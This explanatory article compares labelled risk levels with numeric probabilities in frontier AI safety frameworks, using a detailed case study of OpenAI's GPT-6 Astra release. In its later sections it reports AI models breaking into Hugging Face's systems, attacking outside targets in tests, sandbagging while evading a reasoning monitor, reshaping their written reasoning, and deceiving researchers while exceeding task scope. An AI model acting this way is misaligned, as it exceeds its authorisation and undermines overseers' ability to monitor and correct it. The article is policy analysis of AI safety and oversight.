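# Risk levels or numeric probabilities in frontier AI safety frameworks

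## How AI companies state risk: levels, words and numbers

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its most capable general-purpose AI models. The risks are AI help in making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on a new scale, developers losing control of their models, and AI speeding up AI research faster than people can supervise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have since published their own. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now expect large developers to have one.

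Most of these companies sort models or risks into a few levels, such as High and Critical, and describe the remaining risk in phrases such as "very unlikely". They rarely put a number on the chance of harm. People disagree about whether the labels inform readers and guide decisions as well as numbers would, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing a few terms.

### The basic terms

Probability is how likely a stated event is over a stated period, for example a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses a particular model to start an epidemic within a year. Severity is how bad the event would be. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe once it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold is far lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements.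 Its definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. For example, if a model could coach a beginner through making a toxin but filters stop nearly all requests for this help, the residual risk is the danger from the few that get through.

A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers safeguards or other action once a model has it. One example from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. A hypothetical example is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no threshold of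 this form in their frameworks.

A model's risk can change while its capability stays the same. In an example with made-up figures, 20 groups a year try to use a model for a biological attack, the safeguards fail against 5% of them, and each group that gets through has a 2% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year, or about one every 50 years. The model's capability mainly affects the 2%. Better filters could cut the 5% to 1%, which would reduce the risk to a fifth without making the model less capable. A wider release might raise the number of groups. To find how much risk the model added, an assessor would also have to subtract the attacks that the same groups would have managed without it. This is why companies define their thresholds against a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access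 to the tools of 2021, and Google compares with a world that has no generative AI.

### One label, three jobs

A risk label can describe what a model can do, indicate how likely harm is, or trigger an action. A hurricane's category describes its wind speed, not its chance of hitting a particular town, though the town may have a rule to evacuate at Category 3. Someone who hears only "Category 5" on the radio could easily confuse these three things, as could someone who hears only that a model is rated "Critical".

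In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" is a level of capability that triggers an action, not a probability of harm. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its judgment on tests in which Astra scored 100% on an exploit-writing benchmark and, in expert-led trials, broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

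In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model within weeks. In the system card (the safety document that goes with a release), OpenAI (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

That release makes sense if "Critical" is read as a statement about capability rather than a forecast of disaster. The model can do dangerous things, and the company believes that its protections will hold. But the whole judgement about likelihood rests on the words "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI attached no figure to them. Readers therefore learn more about what Astra can do than about how much danger OpenAI was prepared to accept.

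The label led OpenAI to act. The company reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It had also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after other OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is less clear how closely these steps matched the 2025 text, which calls for a halt to further development of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In the September announcement, OpenAI describes particular safeguards at length and concludes that they are enough.

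### What the levels describe

OpenAI tracks three areas, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High applies to capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical to those that could open a qualitatively new route to such harm, without ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

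This text dates from April 2025 and is due to be replaced. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been imaginary, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, and in September OpenAI was still classifying Astra against the old thresholds. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

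OpenAI also uses a second set of labels, Tiers 1 to 3, in its governance framework. OpenAI (2026) published that framework in May and called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. Tier 1 covers models that give only minor help, a band the Preparedness Framework does not name. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation.

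Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, is built around five Critical Capability Levels. To set them, Google traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of abilities the model would need. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the acceleration of AI research and its full automation. Each is numbered 1 and there is no level 2 yet, so in practice each is a single threshold that a model has either crossed or not. Google has also added two lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be "significant but not severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google could no longer rule out that they might significantly undermine human control.

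Google sets alert thresholds short of its Critical Capability Levels as early warnings, based on test results, expert assessments and other information. Because models improve between full assessments, the gap gives the company time to notice that a model is approaching a Critical Capability Level before it gets there. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be only to move the alert threshold.

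Anthropic has largely stopped using levels. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a policy page updated on 2 December. The company still uses AI Safety Levels to name the protections it already has in place, but it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future capabilities. It now uses a table with four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. Another covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and might plausibly commit sabotage, and the last covers the automation of research.

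Meta's framework, published in February 2025, sorted models into Moderate, High and Critical according to how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic plan. A model was Critical if it would uniquely enable such a plan and the risk could not be mitigated in the proposed deployment. Good enough safeguards would therefore keep a model out of Meta's Critical category, whereas a model with excellent safeguards can still be Critical under OpenAI's definition, as Astra was. Comparing the two companies by label alone means comparing capability before safeguards with something close to residual risk.

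A label can also reflect a company's uncertainty. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that a "High" label may reflect either a demonstrated ability or inconclusive tests.

### What crossing a line sets off

At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model and security controls during development. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

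For each Critical Capability Level, Google recommends a level of security against model theft, using a scale from the research institute RAND: a strengthened level 2 for misuse risks, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, and level 4 for one that fully automates AI research. Google also requires an assessment of residual risk, backed by a safety case, which an internal governance body must accept before external deployment. A Tracked Capability Level calls for the residual risk assessment without the safety case.

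Anthropic links thresholds to actions most loosely. Its table sets the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" for each threat and explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. Crossing some thresholds still has fixed consequences. A model that passes the threshold for automated AI research counts as "highly capable", and if the public report on such a model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version.

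### How companies put likelihood into words

Because the levels mostly describe capability, companies have to state the chance of harm another way. They generally use verbal probabilities, which are words that express likelihood without a number. Google will accept the risk from a model at its stealth threshold if, among other possible grounds, the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it materially dangerous. For misuse, it asks whether its safeguards have brought residual risk to "an acceptable level". Google admits that such assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing.

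Google defines several of its critical levels by "additional expected harm at severe scale". Strictly, expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, added up over all the events in question. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths both come to 10 expected deaths. Google gives no value for probability or severity, so the phrase describes the concern, but an outsider could not use it to calculate whether a model had reached one of these levels.

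Anthropic frames its recommendations as comparisons. At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its models. This wording does not specify the baseline risk. Doubling a risk of one in fifty adds far more risk than doubling a risk of one in a million, yet either could count as a significant increase. The Risk Reports partly address this problem, since Anthropic has promised to discuss the remaining risk there in absolute terms.

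Anthropic (2026) has said that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states the main claims about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in ordinary language. Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support the second conclusion: such misalignment is unlikely given experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given experiments with deliberately bad training, somewhat unlikely given the particular training these models had, and unlikely given the company's tests of them.

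None of the four is as strong as the conclusion. That can be acceptable, because several pieces of moderately good evidence can add up to a strong case, but how strong depends on whether they are independent. If the same blind spot could undermine all four, they are worth little more than one. An assessor who combined them as numbers would have to make an assumption about independence and show it in the calculation, while an assessor using words can leave it unstated.

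OpenAI says in its governance framework that it currently estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It may have numeric estimates, but the framework's tier tables give no probabilities of harm. The company writes that its weapons tiers quantify capabilities, but these tiers, like the others, are described in words, such as "minimal advantage" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

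### Figures that are not probabilities of harm

Numbers do appear in the frameworks, often in quite precise form. Most of them measure something other than the chance of harm.

Some companies use numbers to define capability thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is met either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks), sustained for several months. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as "within a factor of 5". The threshold is also met if AI progress runs at double the earlier rate and research automated by AI is plausibly a substantial cause, such that further acceleration seems likely.

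The company uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate therefore means a gain of about 81-fold in one year, rather than the 18-fold a casual reader might expect.

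The same table is much less precise a few rows up. A model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no figure for how much help is significant. Footnotes make parts of the row on new weapons more precise. That row concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19 and expertise that perhaps hundreds of people have. Precision therefore varies by threat within a single policy. The policy is most precise about quantities the company can observe directly in its own laboratories, and least precise about outcomes that depend on what people outside the company do with the model.

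xAI went furthest towards numeric limits. In its August 2025 framework it set a ceiling on how often a model may answer restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons: fewer than 1 in 20. For loss of control it used MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will state things it has otherwise shown it does not believe, and required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. An outsider who ran the same tests could check either limit, which is more than anyone can do with "acceptable level".

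These are test scores, though, and it is hard to estimate a probability of harm from them. If the 1 in 20 figure meant that each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure might be higher or lower, because real attempts are not independent and companies can ban users who keep trying. Even with an answer, a person would still be far from having a weapon. Similarly, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round its restrictions, against 59% for its predecessor. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved, but it is not an estimate of how likely a serious attack is.

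### What the European Code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most developed official rules on the format of a risk estimate. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk.

Measure 3.4 of that chapter requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, so a company could comply without giving any numbers. The examples include a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

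Measure 4.1 of the Code covers how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and it mainly uses levels. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond what the model has reached. They may also include risk estimates in the tiers but don't have to. OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers follow this pattern closely, including the statement that the system "incorporates risk estimates and other suitable metrics".

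The two measures require every signatory to consider probability but allow it to set the deciding threshold by capability. Regulators have in effect left the choice of format to the companies, and there are broadly three views on which they should choose. Defenders of labelled levels hold that assessors can test for a capability and tie it to a definite action, whereas a probability of catastrophe would be a guess presented as a measurement. Advocates of numeric probabilities answer that every decision to release a model already relies on such a guess, and that companies should state it, with its uncertainty, so that others can check it against a limit. A third group would keep the levels but define their boundaries with numbers, and would ask for a written safety case to explain the reasoning that numbers leave out.

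## The case for labelled levels

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI argue for levels jointly through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. These companies would have to follow any stricter rule, but in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) the Forum concedes that risk thresholds have "the most direct link" to the effects on society. It defends capability thresholds mainly by arguing that companies can use them now.

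### What capability thresholds offer

Before releasing a model, a company can test a capability by repeating a task hundreds of times, such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol, but nobody can run trials of a catastrophe. Aviation regulators do limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) points out that they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record. The Forum adds that aviation safety deals mostly with accidents, while AI frameworks focus more on people who are trying to cause harm. Unlike a faulty engine part, an attacker may switch to another method when one is blocked.

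A few years without an AI-enabled catastrophe are too little data to show that the risk is small. If the chance were the same every year, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only chances above about 63% a year. Showing from experience alone that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Any estimate of a risk that small has to come from expert opinion and from modelling the steps that lead to harm, and people disagree about how far to trust either.

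The Forum also considered thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms let smaller models do more. The Forum calls capability "an effective compromise" because it is more closely tied to harm, though harder to measure.

Another argument for levels is that they let a company decide what it will do before it has a finished model and a launch date. The Forum describes two thresholds in sequence. At the first, the company judges whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without safeguards. At the second, it judges whether, with safeguards, it is acceptable to deploy the model or keep training it. The Forum says this "if-then" structure keeps companies from building expensive protections too early or starting on them too late. It expects decisions to become more ad hoc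 without thresholds agreed in advance.

Levels also give people a public standard to cite. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared its members' policies and found that they use slightly different versions of one core biological threshold: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat. An employee, regulator or journalist who thinks a model has crossed that threshold can cite the published wording and a test result.

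Finally, a label does not imply precision. The Forum notes that where numbers for AI risk exist, they often come from consulting experts. If such an estimate were written as "1 in 10,000", readers could mistake it for the same kind of measurement as an aviation figure, which is unlikely with a label such as "High".

### Where the argument is weaker

The Forum admits that "significant" help is ambiguous. Developers must judge for themselves how much help counts as significant, which makes companies harder to compare. The Forum also accepts that a capability threshold can miss what people do with a model after release.

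The advance commitments are looser than the "if-then" description suggests. The Forum's June 2025 survey shows that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each left room to adjust their safeguards if other developers proceeded without similar ones. Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of models that exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others continued.

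Testing a capability also involves opinion, because somebody must decide which score counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test for Critical capability that asks the model to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra's measured score was 0.40. The threshold rests on expert opinion, which is the same kind of evidence that makes the Forum wary of numeric risk estimates.

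A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. OpenAI describes its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more time might reveal more. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this uninstructed, but concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. A careful company therefore can't wait for proof that a model is dangerous, and OpenAI didn't wait for it with Astra.

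### Acting before the evidence was complete

On 6 August 2026, with a few days of test results and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection against theft of the model. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, presents this as the framework working as planned. OpenAI wrote the first version of the framework in December 2023, well before any model came near these levels, and prepared in the same way in June 2025 when its models approached the High threshold for biology.

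This is good evidence for levels. The company acted publicly on a suspicion, at some disadvantage to itself. Acting early makes sense whenever a pause would do much less harm than the danger it might prevent. If carrying on with an unprotected Critical model would do 50 times as much harm as a pause, the pause is worth it once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. OpenAI did not need to agree on a figure like that before it acted, which probably saved time. The drawback is that "cannot rule out" could mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance, and readers could not tell which from the announcement.

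By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra Critical, a level that requires the ability to attack hardened systems with little or no human help. OpenAI relied on public benchmarks, its own newer tests, expert-supervised trials and testing by an outside company.

Astra's perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark overstated its ability. OpenAI suspected that some of the old security flaws in the benchmark had appeared in Astra's training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra's success rate on that test was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family.

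The expert-led trials are more directly relevant to the definition. Specialists watched for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. It broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version tested lacked some of the public product's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. In a separate trial, it needed no more than 12 hours to find a way to take full control of a hardened operating system.

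The outside tester, the security company Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the two sets of tests used different targets. Still, the definition depends on the word "hardened" and doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have rated Astra High.

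Outsiders could read the threshold and follow OpenAI's argument that Astra had crossed it, but they could not repeat the most important trials. OpenAI withheld the product names because the flaws might still be unpatched. That is a sound reason for secrecy, and it would apply equally to the evidence behind a numeric estimate.

### The label and the Hugging Face break-in

The label may not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI was already dealing with its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which it had disclosed shortly before the Astra finding. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but not Astra.

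Some of the slowdown clearly came from the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the break-in the company paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also attributed a wider change in thinking across the AI companies to the Hugging Face incident.

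The level also led to other steps. Until 7 August, OpenAI's new monitoring rule covered training and evaluations that involved tools. Once the company decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools. It gave the same reason for requiring its strictest security for all work on Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet that standard. The monitoring also required substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about a fifth of what the monitored work used.

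It is harder to tell what caused the two-week pause in some frontier training. On 18 August OpenAI cited the break-in, the possible Critical rating and the speed of its own research together. On 1 September it described the pause as coming after the Hugging Face incident and as a way to harden its training systems. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also noted that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold.

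The break-in most likely started the tightening, and the level led OpenAI to extend it to everything it did with Astra. The company might have protected Astra anyway after the break-in. But later in September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, which it judged to be High but below Critical in cybersecurity, and gave them the safeguards it had used for the previous generation. OpenAI therefore gave models released in the same month, after the same break-in, different protections according to their level.

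### The decision to release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added, including monitoring customers' tool-using sessions for signs that the model was acting without authorisation. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. This restriction has a downside, because the same abilities help defenders. In one test, which asked Astra to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, it completed 2.4% of requests under its standard settings and 92% under the settings for vetted security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work.

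OpenAI's leadership based its decision partly on an internal report on the safeguards, and the system card summarizes that report. The summary lists three catastrophes the safeguards are meant to prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. It gives no probability for any of them, before or after safeguards.

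The card reports many test results, and some of them help explain why a company might hesitate to turn them into a probability. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The rate depended heavily on the wording, and nobody knows which wording is closer to what real users will write. Astra also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it could behave differently outside a test.

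Yet OpenAI had to decide, and it did so by weighing conflicting results. Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor but was also harder to monitor. In a test of whether models can shape their written reasoning on request, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that the better alignment results still made it confident in releasing the model. It also wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but didn't give the limit. OpenAI may well have judged correctly, but readers can't see how much weight it gave to the alignment gains and to the loss of monitoring.

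In the Forum's terms, OpenAI defined the first threshold in some detail and the second hardly at all. The arguments for levels apply mostly to the first. Testers can check whether a model exploits a hardened browser, and a company can prepare protections for when it does. Whether those protections are enough depends on how likely harm remains, which a capability level doesn't measure. OpenAI is not unusual. According to the Forum's survey, Amazon asked whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms".

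### A model stopped without a level

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had been expected to launch it in October, as a major improvement at working without human help.

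These were failures of alignment, and OpenAI did not need a new capability level to act on them. GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical and gone on sale, but OpenAI held back its successor because of how it behaved. A capability scale can't distinguish between two models that could do the same damage but differ in how likely they are to do it. A defender of levels could reply that the Critical rating had already raised the standard of behaviour OpenAI expected from Astra models. This is plausible, because OpenAI had listed a very high standard of alignment among the protections such models need.

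But the standard lacks the main advantages that the Forum claims for levels, because outsiders can't look it up or check a model against it. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives failure rates on alignment tests but no pass marks. In one test, Astra tried to get around a warning or a block in 19% of trials, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra, but outsiders can't tell from these figures what failure rate would have prevented the release.

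## The case for numeric probabilities

OpenAI accepted some chance of a catastrophe when it released Astra, but did not state how large that chance was. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies and rates AI companies' risk management, argues that any company with a capability threshold does the same. Its essay *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* says such a company is "picking an implicit quantitative risk tolerance", whether or not it realises this. "Risk tolerance" is SaferAI's term for a risk threshold.

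The essay illustrates the point with a conversation that SaferAI's staff say they have had many times. One person thinks a model is too dangerous for its planned safeguards because of a particular attack that could kill more than a million people. The second puts the chance of that attack at about 5%. Asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because the figure can't go much lower and holding back would be at least as risky. The discussion has moved from the risk level to the odds of an attack and how much risk to accept. More tests of the model might help them estimate the odds, but they can't determine by testing whether 5% is too much.

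SaferAI suspects that some developers already make estimates like this but keep them private because "numbers seem unserious". It offers no evidence for this, but its complaint doesn't depend on the suspicion being true. If a company publishes a threshold without the reasoning about risk behind it, outsiders can't dispute that reasoning.

### From a tolerance to a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) sets out SaferAI's alternative, which starts with the risk tolerance. Ideally, this is a probability multiplied by a severity, per unit of time, such as expected deaths per year. Where severity is hard to count, the tolerance can limit the probability of a described event. The paper's example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Once the figure is written down, anyone can examine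 it. This one looks generous, because a 10% chance every year gives about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one such event in a decade.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to choose the tolerance through democratic processes, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic aircraft failures. Until then, they want each company to set its own tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

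Next, the company works out how a model could cause harm and divides each route into steps it can measure. One step might be a criminal group using the model to find a flaw in a firm's software. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also from SaferAI, uses three quantities for each scenario: how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to take place, and how much harm would result. A model's test scores are only inputs to this calculation. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that studies of capability alone often miss how attackers behave and which targets they choose.

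They also warn that the steps may depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers can complete one step of an attack, and half can complete another. If the two abilities were unrelated, a quarter of attackers could complete both. But if the same skilled attackers can complete each step, half can complete both, and multiplying the two probabilities understates the risk by a factor of two.

The company then converts the tolerance into a limit and a matching target. The limit applies to a Key Risk Indicator, a measurable sign of danger that is usually a score on a capability test. The target applies to a Key Control Indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often people bypass them. When a model's score crosses the limit, the safeguards must meet the target. The risk model determines the target once the company has set the tolerance and the limit.

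In the earlier made-up case, 20 groups a year try to use a model for a biological attack. A certain test score might mean that each group that gets past the safeguards has a 2% chance of success. If the tolerance is 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century, the safeguards can fail against at most 2.5% of the groups, because 20 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 0.01. If the next model raises the chance of success to 4%, the safeguards can fail against only 1.25%.

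Campos and colleagues suggest connecting test scores to real events through Delphi surveys, which question a panel of experts over several rounds. A panel might decide which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to be able to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. A score on those tasks would then correspond to a real-world risk, which most benchmark scores do not.

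A company can also divide the tolerance between abilities, allowing more risk from coding, for instance, if it expects coding to bring the most benefit. If it can't reach a safeguard target, it must pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues recommend that companies do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

SaferAI therefore keeps capability thresholds and the "if-then" commitments that the Frontier Model Forum values, but a company would have to derive its thresholds from a stated amount of risk.

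The weakest part of the method is the link between test scores and risk. In the one complete example Campos and colleagues give, a company whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, must maintain level 3 security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They label the example fictional and acknowledge in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish.

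Even a poor numeric estimate has one advantage over a phrase, because events can show that it was wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* compares a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage with a forecast of a tenfold increase. If yearly figures then show no change, the tenfold forecast has clearly failed and the forecasters can look for their mistake, whereas people may still be able to defend the vaguer one. Such checks work well for cybercrime, which is frequent. They work much less well for an event that nobody expects in a given century, although people can still check some of the steps leading up to it.

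Numbers can also show where experts disagree. According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers can use quantitative models to identify the main sources of uncertainty and to compare AI risks with established threats in other fields. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one expects many more attackers and the other expects much weaker safeguards.

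### When a delay is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule generalizes the reasoning behind a precautionary pause and shows why a decision-maker might need a numeric probability. Suppose a company can release a model now or delay it to strengthen the safeguards. Releasing now carries a probability p of a catastrophe that costs L, so its expected cost is p × L. Delaying costs C and removes the risk, so it is worth it when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

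If delaying a release costs $200 million and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the company should delay when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2%. Suppose the company's assessors rate the risk "low", a label they use for anything from 0.01% to 1%. If the true figure is 0.05%, the expected loss is $50 million and the company should release. If it is 0.8%, the expected loss is $800 million, four times the cost of waiting, and the company should delay. An executive who sees only the word "low" can't tell which situation the company is in.

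The company could solve this problem by ending the "low" band at 0.2%, but the right cutoff depends on the cost of the delay. It would be 0.02% for a short delay that costs $20 million and 2% for a long one that costs $2 billion. With a single probability estimate, the company could make all three decisions without redrawing the bands for each one.

Most real choices are more complicated than this rule assumes. If the delay only halved the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.4%, because the company would be spending $200 million to avoid half the expected loss. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Anyone who thinks a society should pay extra to avoid a catastrophe would delay at a lower probability.

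### The risk from many releases

OpenAI alone released three GPT-6 models in September 2026, and the public bears the combined risk from all of them. If each of 20 releases independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Someone who approved each release individually might not have accepted that total risk.

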